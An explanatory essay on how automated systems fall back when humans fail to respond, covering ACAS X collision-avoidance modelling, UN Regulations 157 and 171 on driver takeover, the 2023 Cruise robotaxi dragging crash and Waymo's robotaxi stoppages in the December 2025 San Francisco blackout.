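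Pilots may hesitate partly because most advisories are unnecessary. In more than four years of US monitoring, 51% came from aircraft that were flying by sight with a normal vertical separation of 500 feet. Another 12% came from approaches to parallel runways, where some operators switch resolution advisories off because they interrupt so often. An aircraft with them switched off will also not make a coordinated manoeuvre in a real emergency. A pilot who has seen many false alarms may reasonably doubt the next one, especially with the other aircraft in view.

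Better training could help. The Boeing's pilots had practised responding to TCAS in a simulator, whereas the Tupolev's had received mainly theoretical instruction and some practice on the ground. But a system that has to work on every flight must also handle crews that respond late, weakly or not at all.

### ACAS X and the cost of a wrong guess

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which Lincoln Laboratory began developing for the FAA, replaces most of TCAS's hand-written rules with a calculation. It treats an encounter as a *Markov decision process*, a model with a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a penalty for each step. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

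In Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's version, a state contains the aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds, and their horizontal distance and motion. It also contains the current advisory and the pilot's response to it. The actions are to stay silent or to issue, strengthen, weaken, reverse or end an advisory. Small random accelerations represent uncertainty about where the aircraft will go. The costs are

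- 1 for a near mid-air collision,
- 0.01 for a first advisory,
- 0.009 for strengthening it,
- 0.01 for reversing it, and
- minus 0.000001 (a tiny reward) for each step without an advisory.

These figures determine how readily the system alerts. Leaving aside any later penalties, a first advisory is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of a near collision by more than one percentage point. If the penalty for a first advisory were lower, the system would alert more often, and pilots might take it less seriously.

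*Dynamic programming* then finds the best action for every state. It starts at the moment of a potential collision, where the costs are known, and works backwards using the formula

J<sub>k</sub>(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min J<sub>k−1</sub>(s′, a′)

Here J<sub>k</sub>(s, a) is the expected total cost of taking action a in state s with k steps left. C is the immediate cost, and T is the probability of reaching each next state s′. The minimum means the system will choose the action a′ with the lowest expected cost once it reaches s′. The sum runs over all possible next states, so bad outcomes count even if they are unlikely.

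In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.044 for telling the pilot to descend, 0.046 for saying nothing and 0.055 for telling the pilot to climb. The system therefore told the pilot to descend. TCAS gave the same instruction 6 seconds later, which was too late to prevent a near collision.

A desktop computer does this calculation before the flight. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that it takes about 10 minutes and produces a table of roughly 300 megabytes, which can cover as many as 10 million states. Once a second, the system on board estimates the current state from its sensors and looks up the best action, which is sometimes to wait. If the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude, a short delay may reveal which one will end up higher and avoid an advisory that the system would have to reverse.

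### A pilot who may not respond

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer built two models of how the system's own pilot responds. In both, the pilot has a 1/6 chance of responding when the first advisory appears and at each one-second step after that. The average delay is 5 seconds, as in TCAS, but a third of pilots still have not responded by then, and about one in seven have not responded after 10 seconds.

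The models differ in how the pilot responds when the advisory changes. In the simpler model, with 13 response states, the pilot follows the new advisory with probability 1/4 and otherwise follows neither. In the 49-state model, a pilot who was following the old advisory continues to follow it with probability 3/4. This makes a late reversal more dangerous, so the resulting table includes reversals in a wider range of situations to leave more time.

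The system can't directly observe whether the pilot has decided to respond, so it uses Bayes' rule to infer this from the aircraft's vertical speed. It then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across the possibilities. In the simulated encounter, its estimated probability that the pilot was complying started near zero and was 0.95 ten seconds after the pilot began to comply.

The models do not include crews that have decided not to comply. They keep the chance of a response at 1/6 per second however long a crew has gone without responding, so they imply that fewer than 1% of crews would ignore a first advisory for as long as the Tupolev's did. If 5% of crews never responded (an invented figure) and the rest followed the model, the probability that an unresponsive crew was one of those 5% would be 28% after 10 seconds and 49% after 15. A system that allowed for such crews would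 have reason to abandon its first plan sooner.

The researchers simulated half a million encounters to test the value of planning for non-compliance. They compared TCAS with three tables, one of which assumed that every pilot responds exactly on time. The results below are near collisions per million encounters.

| System | Pilots respond on time | Pilots follow the 13-state model | Pilots follow the 49-state model |
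|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 113 | 269 | 206 |
| Table that assumes compliance | 58 | 140 | 93 |
| Table based on the 13-state model | 59 | 72 | 65 |
| Table based on the 49-state model | 73 | 79 | 67 |

The table that assumes compliance works well when pilots comply, but its near collisions more than double under the 13-state model. The 13-state table does about as well with punctual pilots and much better with unreliable ones. The standard errors average about 10%, so the difference between 58 and 59 is not meaningful. The 49-state table does somewhat worse with punctual pilots, so planning for non-compliance can worsen results when pilots comply. All three tables issued advisories in 12% to 13% of encounters, compared with 48% for TCAS.

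This is good evidence for planning over several possible responses, but it doesn't show that ACAS X would have prevented the Überlingen collision. The other aircraft in these simulations had no collision avoidance system, so the two aircraft didn't have to coordinate, and the sensors were perfect. The unreliable pilots also behaved according to the models used to build two of the tables, and real pilots may be unreliable in other ways.

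Kochenderfer and colleagues later tested a more developed version of ACAS X on recorded and simulated traffic. This version reduced collision risk by 47% and alerts by 40% compared with TCAS. The paper also gives a 54% improvement in safety, but its risk ratios of 0.048 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS fit the lower figure. Alerts fell by 56% for aircraft with a planned vertical separation of 500 feet and by 78% for those with 1,000 feet. They rose by 38% on parallel approaches, which the model did not explicitly include. Fewer false alarms might make pilots more willing to comply, but a simulation with fixed response probabilities would not show this benefit.

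### Versions for drones

The airliner version of ACAS X coordinates the same way TCAS does, because aircraft using the two systems fly in the same airspace. Drones need a different approach because they may be unable to climb or descend as fast as an airliner, and they have to avoid aircraft without transponders, which TCAS can't detect. ACAS X can detect those aircraft with cameras, infrared sensors or radar, provided the sensors are accurate enough.

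*ACAS X*, a web page by the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, lists ACAS Xu for large drones and ACAS sXu for small ones, alongside Xa for airliners and Xr for helicopters and urban air mobility. It reports billions of hours of virtual test flights for the whole family. Such tests can reveal rare failures, but they do not amount to approval for routine flights, and their results depend on how realistically the simulated aircraft and pilots behave.

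Coordination is harder for small aircraft because they cannot send messages over TCAS's data link. In 2012, Kochenderfer and colleagues expected small aircraft to include coordination messages in the position reports they broadcast. If a drone receives no such message, it has to choose a manoeuvre that leaves enough room whether the other aircraft climbs, descends or stays level.

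## Cars whose driver does not take over, and the Cruise crash of 2023

An automated lane keeping system drives by itself on motorways and signals the driver to take over when it reaches the limit of what it can handle. Unlike an airline crew that receives a collision warning while already flying the aircraft, the driver may have spent the last half hour watching a film on the car's screen, or may be asleep or ill. The car can usually wait longer for a response than an aircraft can, because it can keep driving in the meantime.

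### The request to take over

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what the car should do next. It applies to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original 2021 text covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h in January 2023, according to GlobalAutoRegs' version history, *UN R157*.

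The regulation calls the request a "transition demand". If the driver does not respond, the car begins a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, an automatic procedure that brings it to a standstill in the least dangerous place it can reach. The stopped state at the end is the *minimal risk condition*. The distinction matters because a car can do harm during the manoeuvre even if it ends up stopped in a safe place.

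| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual warning, adds a sound or vibration, and switches off films and other distractions on its screens |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Intensifies the warning and includes one that the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre, turns on the hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s² |
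| Standstill | Switches the system off, leaves the hazard lights on and stays put until somebody moves it manually |

The regulation requires the system to "escalate" the request within 4 seconds, which only means giving a stronger signal. If the driver puts a hand on the wheel, the system must still confirm that they are attentive before ending the request, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Otherwise it might hand the car to somebody who had grabbed the wheel half asleep. Drivers can also take over by holding the wheel and steering, braking or accelerating.

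The system checks that the driver is available before it needs them to take over. It issues a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It also looks for at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it does not detect them, it warns the driver, and if the driver does not respond within 15 seconds, it must issue the takeover request.

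Suppose a driver loses consciousness at 130 km/h. If the system takes the full time allowed at each step and starts the manoeuvre as early as permitted, the car travels for 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds, or nearly 2 km, before it begins to stop. The system has to keep driving and avoiding collisions throughout, which limits the danger. A severe fault in the car or the system could prevent this, so the regulation then allows the manoeuvre to start immediately.

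### Drivers who should have been watching

UN Regulation 171 covers a different case, in which a driver who should be supervising the car becomes disengaged. It applies to driver control assistance systems, which may steer and control the speed but, according to the official text, can perform only part of the driving task. The system checks whether the driver is engaged, can request hands on the wheel, and has a "driver unavailability response" for a driver who stays disengaged.

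Both regulations therefore move from warnings to a response that doesn't depend on the driver. But under Regulation 157, a driver who is watching a film has done nothing wrong, and the request to take over is the first sign that anything has changed. Under Regulation 171, the same driver has already stopped providing the supervision the car relies on, and the car may be unable to handle whatever comes up while it waits. That makes a ten-second wait harder to justify than under Regulation 157.

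More prompts are not always better, as the earlier example of the elderly resident showed. A proposal of April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let systems withhold hands-on requests on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. This would spare attentive drivers some pointless reminders, but it would also remove one way to find out whether a driver is still there, so systems would rely more on eye tracking. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a March 2026 draft that changes the criteria for visual engagement and the response to an unavailable driver. According to the Council of the EU, amendments to Regulations 157 and 171 were on the agenda of the UN's vehicle forum in June 2026, so the 2023 figures for Regulation 157 may have changed.

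### How far the car travels

A car keeps moving while it waits for the driver to take over. If it holds its speed for 10 seconds and then brakes steadily at 4 m/s², it travels the following distances.

| Speed | During the wait | While braking | Total | Time to standstill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | about 200 m | 14 seconds |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | about 525 m | 19 seconds |

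The first distance is proportional to the speed and the braking distance to the square of the speed, so slightly more than doubling the speed makes the braking distance almost five times as long. Gentler braking would lengthen it further.

Some events are predictable, such as reaching the exit where the motorway part of a trip ends. The regulation requires the system to ask the driver to take over early enough for the car to stop before such an event if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, that means asking at least 525 metres before the exit. If a load falls off a lorry 200 metres ahead, the distance is too short for this, so the car has to brake or steer round the load without waiting for the driver.

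The main danger of stopping in a motorway lane is being hit from behind after the car has stopped. If the driver behind takes 2 seconds to react (an assumed figure) and then also brakes at 4 m/s², they need 68 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 235 metres from 130 km/h. The longer distance may be further than they can see at night or round a bend. Hazard lights help only if the driver can see them from that far away.

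Stopping in lane is therefore a tolerable fallback in slow traffic but a poor one at motorway speeds. The regulation allows systems to operate above 60 km/h only if they can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. They don't have to change lanes every time, because a lane change must reduce the overall risk, and sometimes there is no shoulder or gap.

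A car that is pulling over may also make other drivers brake harder. In an ordinary lane change, it must not make an approaching vehicle brake at more than 3 m/s². During a minimal risk manoeuvre, it need only aim to keep that braking below 3.7 m/s². This is reasonable if making one driver brake slightly harder prevents a car from stopping in a fast lane. But a lane change is safe only if the car can detect what is around it. Although a driver's failure to respond doesn't usually affect the car's sensors, a collision can make them less reliable.

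### The crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was driving in San Francisco with nobody on board. A pedestrian crossed the road ahead against a red signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one because oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi.

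In January 2024, Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combines the two into a single timeline and advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
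| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote operators connect while it is still moving |
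| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The second movement dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with severe injuries.

It is debatable whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculates that the software would have had to command braking at the moment she landed in the robotaxi's lane, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have been too slow. But there were earlier signs of danger. The software predicted the paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian and checked each for a conflict with the robotaxi's own path, but it did not check whether the two might collide with each other.

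If the robotaxi had started braking at 4 m/s² half a second after the Nissan hit the pedestrian, it would have stopped within 12 metres, about half the distance it actually travelled before it hit her. Exponent nevertheless concludes that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision. By Exponent's own figures, this would be true only if the robotaxi took more than 2.1 seconds to react, which is plausible for a surprised human but very slow for a computer.

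### Why it drove on

The car dragged the pedestrian because its collision detection software used an inaccurate estimate of the pedestrian's position and classified the frontal impact as a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but to stop in the outermost lane after the kind of side collision it had registered. Exponent calls the wrong classification the root cause.

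A map error also contributed. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it could have followed the instruction by staying where it was. But its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software looked for somewhere else to stop. If either the classification or the map had been correct, the robotaxi would probably not have moved off.

The vehicle's body hid much of the area near the impact from its lidar, which measures distances with laser light. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the ordinary sense, so everything the robotaxi did after the impact followed from its design. Koopman considers that design inadequate for the situation.

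The dragging ended because of a safeguard that did not depend on detecting the pedestrian. Her body resisted the movement, making the left rear wheel turn at a different rate from the others, and the software stopped the car because of the mismatch. According to Quinn Emanuel's account of a meeting the next day, the robotaxi could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over. A check for abnormal movement can work even when the software has not correctly identified the cause. In this case, it took about four seconds of dragging to trigger a stop, so the check is useful as a last defence but a poor substitute for staying still.

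The remote operators connected too late to prevent the robotaxi from moving. Notes from a Cruise meeting the next morning record a suggestion that it moved because remote assistance had classed the crash as a "minor collision", for which a pullover was the designed response. But the robotaxi set off a twentieth of a second after stopping, and the operators connected only while it was pulling over, so their classification can't have caused it to set off. The operators saw and heard the collision, but it was a bystander who called the emergency services, and Koopman found no indication that anyone at Cruise did. When the rescuers arrived, they had to use the robotaxi's communication link to ask the operators to keep it still.

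### A fallback that needs the right diagnosis

Pulling over is a sensible fallback when a car has detected a flat tyre and a clear lane beside it, but it is dangerous when the car has just hit something and has not located it. The robotaxi used the same faulty estimate of the pedestrian's position to classify the collision and to choose its response. Its fallback was therefore least reliable in the kind of situation where it was most likely to need one.

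An invented example shows how certain the software would have to be before it moved. Suppose that 10% of collisions leave a person under the car and that the other 90% are side impacts that do not. A classifier gets 98% of each kind right. If it reports a side impact, the probability that somebody is under the car is

0.1 × 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.98) = 0.0023, or about 1 in 440.

If driving off with a person underneath is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane for another minute, the car should wait unless the probability that someone is under it is below 1 in 10,000. To meet that standard, the classifier could miss no more than about 1 in 1,100 people under the car, so 98% accuracy is not nearly enough.

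The actual robotaxi had less reason for confidence than this example suggests. It had tracked a pedestrian until shortly after another car hit her a few feet away, then lost her, and it had braked for an obstacle that its software assumed might be a vulnerable road user. Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath. A sensor that can't see under the car can't rule out that someone is there.

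A short wait could have supplied the missing evidence, since the remote operators connected within five seconds. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for their confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. The operators would have needed more time to understand the scene, but even a minute's delay on a city street with a 25 mph speed limit matters little compared with the injury it might prevent.

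### The trouble with staying put

A rule that a car must always freeze after a surprise would cause its own accidents. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind. A car that freezes on a level crossing is in the path of a train. And staying put may leave a wheel on top of somebody, as happened when the robotaxi finally stopped with a tyre on the pedestrian's leg. (Even then, the rescuers wanted it to stay there until they could free her.)

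Cruise also had evidence that unnecessary stops were harmful. Smart Cities Dive reports complaints about stranded Cruise vehicles almost from the start of the service in 2022, and accusations that they interfered with emergency vehicles. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged the company to design its robotaxis to clear the road quickly, which he agrees is normally desirable. The harm grows when many vehicles stop at once, as Waymo's robotaxis did during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. That incident also led to a dispute about what counts as a minimal risk condition.

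These objections are strong against freezing in every case but weaker against waiting after a collision. Cruise reported that this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving, and its chief executive took that as a sign that the accident was an "edge case". If such collisions are that rare, a brief wait after each one would add little to a city's congestion.

The car still needs a default for when the remote operators don't answer, and the right one depends on the road and on how reliable the car's information still is. On a slow city street after a collision, it should stay where it is, turn on its hazard lights and get somebody to look underneath. On a fast road, it may have to move to the shoulder despite some uncertainty, especially if the road bars pedestrians and the car has hit another vehicle. If the driver is merely asleep and the sensors work normally,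 there is less reason to doubt the car's information about the lane beside it than after a collision.

Regulation 157 partly reflects this. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the car must not move off without manual input, so the fallback can't include a second, automatic manoeuvre after the stop. After an emergency stop to avoid a collision, however, the car may drive off by itself, which makes sense if the danger has passed. If there has been a collision that a competent and careful human driver would have recognised, the car has to respond as national traffic law requires, for example by stopping, even if its software classified the impact wrongly. According to Exponent, an alert driver in the robotaxi would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

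### Rules for cars without a driver

A robotaxi has no driver on board to take over, so the ten-second wait no longer applies. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems, the first international one according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation relies on a *safety case*, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the final changes numbered the regulation 185 and amended its fallback requirements.

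A safety case can tailor the fallback to the vehicle and the road better than a single timetable can, but it covers only the scenarios its writers take seriously. Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through this kind of impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". A parallel UN regulation for worldwide use, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also requires manufacturers to monitor and report on their vehicles after deployment. This could reveal missed scenarios if the reports are complete. Cruise's first two reports to the US road safety regulator, filed one and nine days after the crash, did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

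## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

The Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian because it moved before a remote operator could look at the scene. Waymo, by contrast, designs its robotaxis to wait for a human's reply in some situations. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco while hundreds of these cars were on the streets. Many traffic lights went dark, the cars sent more requests than Waymo's staff could answer promptly, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited.

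Waymo's staff therefore failed to respond to the waiting cars that evening, and the cars failed to respond to the ambulance and fire crews waiting for them to move.

### From noon to eight o'clock

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. In a blackout, the car may also ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can safely cross. Waymo (2026) says in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that the car then waits for a reply, which usually comes promptly.

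The city gave its account on 13 February 2026 in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the fire, police and emergency management departments. This timeline combines the two filings.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a robotaxi blocking traffic and have to move it |
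| 15:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to its depots because some of its own buildings have lost power |
| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation start to rise far above their usual number |
| 17:28 | City staff first call Waymo about a robotaxi that is blocking an ambulance |
| 17:43 | A dispatcher calls about a robotaxi blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service; city staff call again about the ambulance |
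| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives most of its reports about robotaxis |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Between about 15:00 and 20:00, the city's emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. They spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one member of staff spent 53 minutes on the line. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, when there was no blackout. According to SFMTA, dispatchers called it five times that day, for a total of 38 minutes, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

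Most reports reached the city after Waymo had suspended its service. A suspension prevents new trips but does not clear cars already standing in the road. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it directed its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to the depots in waves.

### What the 1,593 stoppages were

The city's filing repeats three figures that Waymo had disclosed. 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 23:00. They had 1,593 "stoppage events" of two minutes or more, and 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself, without anyone retrieving it.

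Some accounts give the number of stoppages as the number of cars that stopped. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled ones. Both counts are impossible because only 829 cars were in the area. The same car could stop repeatedly, and there were nearly two stoppages per car on average. Waymo has not disclosed how many different cars stopped.

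A stoppage event also isn't necessarily a failure. The commission defines it as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo argues that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed help, and that the total may include cars waiting in ordinary congestion. The company also reports that its cars successfully crossed intersections with dark traffic lights more than 7,000 times that day. Even if every stoppage had happened at a dark light, there would have been at least four successful crossings per stoppage.

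But the 96% success rate doesn't show that the disruption was minor, because it covers only how stoppages ended and not how long they lasted. A car that waited in a queue for two minutes and a car that blocked an ambulance for 40 minutes each count as one stoppage. Waymo gave the commission more detailed data but claimed confidentiality, so the city doesn't know how long the stoppages lasted or where they happened.

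The city's own records have gaps too. They show 42 separate incidents involving automated vehicles between 14:00 and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved robotaxis blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. SFMTA cautions that

- city staff keep these records to deliver services, and the records can't give a comprehensive view of how the cars affected emergency crews;
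- it is hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut itself; and
- incidents probably went unrecorded because staff were busy with the emergency.

Waymo knows of two cases in which emergency crews moved a car themselves, but the city's records contain at least four. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative, at a hearing before the commission in January, acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles. The city identified three that affected the fire department, including the one involving the ambulance. Although three is a small number, a 40-minute delay could easily be fatal.

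### How the queue grows

A small rise in requests can produce very long waits. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose 780 cars are on the road and ten remote assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can clear 20 a minute. On a normal day, each car sends one request an hour, so 13 arrive each minute and the assistants have time to spare. During a power cut, each car sends two an hour, so 26 arrive each minute and the queue grows by 6 a minute.

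| Time since the power cut | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60 | 3 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 180 | 9 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 360 | 18 minutes |

A test of a single car would not reveal this problem, because the car sends one extra request an hour, which takes an assistant half a minute to answer. The 18-minute wait appears only when hundreds of cars do the same.

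The queue also outlasts its cause. If the power returned after an hour and requests fell back to 13 a minute, the assistants would still need another 51 minutes to catch up. Three extra assistants at the start would have roughly kept pace with the requests, but if they joined after an hour, they would only stop the queue from growing. Reducing the number of requests by a quarter from the start would also have prevented the backlog. (If the cars also repeated unanswered requests, the queue would grow faster, a problem that software engineers know from programs that call an overloaded service.)

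It is unclear how closely this matches Waymo's situation. KQED reported in March 2026 that the company employed 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. However, SFCTA says Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of assistants to cars at the same hearing.

### Why the fallback failed for the fleet

Stopping to ask for help is a reasonable fallback for one car, because other drivers can go around it and an assistant soon replies. During the power cut, neither was true. The streets were already congested because the traffic lights were out, and the assistants were busy with other cars that had stopped for the same reason. A safety analysis will miss this if it treats each car's need for help as an independent event.

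The stopped cars also blocked each other. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points to pictures of this and suggests that staff may have to free particular cars before others. For example, suppose car B is stuck behind car A, but B's request is next in the queue and A's is 300 places behind it. If an assistant tells B that it can cross, B still can't move until A does. By then, the traffic may have changed and B may need another reply.

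Smith also suspects that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. In the invented example, an assistant becomes free every 3 seconds on average. If a car that is blocking an ambulance goes to the front of the queue, it waits about 3 seconds instead of 18 minutes, and the other cars wait 3 seconds longer. The difficulty is finding out which car is blocking the ambulance. On 20 December, dispatchers were supposed to provide that information through the hotline, but they were on hold.

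### Is a stop in a live lane a minimal risk condition?

A car that cannot continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state described earlier. Smith has argued for four years that SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, should add a "floor" to this concept, a minimum that a stopped state must meet to qualify as a minimal risk condition.

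A level 4 system can reach a minimal risk condition without human help, whereas a level 3 system relies on a human who is ready to take over. Smith therefore accepts that a robotaxi is level 4 if it reaches a minimal risk condition or keeps driving safely while it waits for assistance. If it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better classification.

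California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for putting such cars into service, defines a "fallback-ready user" as somebody physically in the driver's seat. A robotaxi has nobody there, so reclassifying it as level 3 would leave it without the person that level depends on. The same rules require a company applying for a first deployment permit to report cars that became immobilised in the previous 12 months if its system is level 4 or 5. For level 3, the company reports system failures instead, so unless the state also changed its rules, reclassification could remove the reports most relevant to this dispute.

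One objection to a floor is that a car sometimes has nowhere to stop except a live lane. Comparing the car with a human driver, as Smith does, resolves much of this objection. A human whose engine failed would also stop in the lane, but would not wait 18 minutes at a dark traffic light for permission to cross.

The comparison also shows that the length of the stop matters, not just the place. A careful driver might pause for 20 seconds at a confusing junction. A useful floor would therefore include a time limit, after which the car must act without the assistant. Waymo describes cars that wait for a reply but mentions no such limit. UN Regulation 157 lets a car start its minimal risk manoeuvre once the driver has failed to respond for ten seconds. A robotaxi could similarly head for the kerb if its assistant has not responded after a minute or two, while there is still room to get there.

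Koopman, whose analysis of the Cruise crash appears above, instead blamed an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not deal with so many cars that needed help at once. He told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars started having problems.

Waymo's later timeline supports the point about delay, because the company saw a marked rise in requests at about 17:00 but did not suspend the service until 55 minutes later. In the invented example, a suspension after 10 minutes would have left 60 requests in the queue, and one after 55 minutes would have left 330. An early suspension would not have solved everything, because the cars still had to cross dark junctions to reach a depot.

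Koopman's distinction between software and operations is harder to maintain because Waymo's software determined how often the cars requested confirmation, and therefore how many assistants the company needed. Either fewer requests or more assistants could have prevented the queue.

### Waymo's account and its changes

Waymo explains that it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was small. They worked in smaller outages, and the company is now adapting them to its current size. By the end of January, Waymo reported two changes:

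- An internal alert warns staff when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase.
- Staff can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives apologised. According to SFCTA, they also described better training for the hotline's staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. KQED reports that Waymo's program manager for incident response said the company had improved staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added.

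If the cars ask less often, they cross more junctions without a human check. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the length of the queue. Suppose a wrong crossing is as bad as blocking a lane for 10,000 minutes, and a car's software estimates the risk of one at 1 in 1,000 (both figures are invented). The expected harm from crossing without confirmation is then equal to 10 minutes of blockage. The car should ask if an assistant would reply in 30 seconds and prevent the error, but cross if the reply would take 18 minutes. If the risk were 1 in 100, it should wait even 18 minutes, preferably at the kerb. A fixed rule for when to ask can't be right for both a quiet evening and a blackout, so the cars need information about the current wait.

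Waymo's two technical changes address this for dark traffic lights. They would help less in an earthquake, when cars might instead send requests about rubble, crowds or closed bridges. Koopman and the city both raise the earthquake scenario. Smith adds that if the wireless network failed, the cars could not receive any assistance and might not receive the new information about the blackout either.

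The city therefore asked the commission to require companies to prepare emergency plans scaled to their fleet size and test them with local agencies. Waymo had told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's rulemaking needed to address. That claim is hard to reconcile with the ambulance's delay, even if Waymo has since fixed the immediate cause.

### Emergency crews as unanticipated counterparts

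Designers can easily include a familiar sight, such as a fire engine with its siren on, in a car's model of traffic. Anticipating everything that crews do at an emergency is harder. They park across lanes, string tape between poles, direct cars the wrong way down a street and wave some drivers through while holding others back. A car whose model does not cover these actions may block the crew or drive into the scene.

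SFMTA describes what San Francisco's firefighters do when a robotaxi is in their way. They first try to direct it with hand signals. If this fails, they try to speak to the company through the car's external speaker or microphone. If the remote staff can't move the car either, the company can release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. Each of these steps takes a firefighter away from the emergency.

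On 8 July 2026, the US road safety agency wrote to all developers of driverless cars, reporting a clear pattern of the cars interfering with emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). The cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency calls this a "functional insufficiency" and rejects the term "edge case", which Cruise's chief executive had used for the 2023 crash. A large fleet will keep encountering emergencies, even though they are rare for any one car.

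The letter asked developers to present solutions at meetings that the agency would schedule by the end of July. Fischer (2026) points out in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that the letter is not a binding rule, names no company and sets no performance standard. On 30 July, the agency announced work on a national performance standard and opened a consultation on new guidance, which is to cover emergency crews, remote assistance and what cars should do after a crash. In the same package, it allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

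A bill introduced by Representative Kevin Mullin would turn the letter's request into law. According to Fischer, it would require calls to a hotline to be answered within 30 seconds, let officials close an area to driverless cars for up to 72 hours, and give the agency two years to set minimum standards. Companies that broke these rules would face civil penalties.

### California's 30 seconds and two minutes

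California already had a similar law, section 38751 of its Vehicle Code (reproduced by FindLaw), which took effect on 1 July 2026. It applies to companies whose cars operate without a human on board, and its main requirements are as follows.

| Situation | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| An emergency official phones the hotline | Have a remote human operator answer within 30 seconds |
| An official at the scene uses the car's two-way voice link | Connect them to a remote human operator within 30 seconds |
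| An official sends an order to leave or avoid an area | Issue a direction to its fleet within two minutes |

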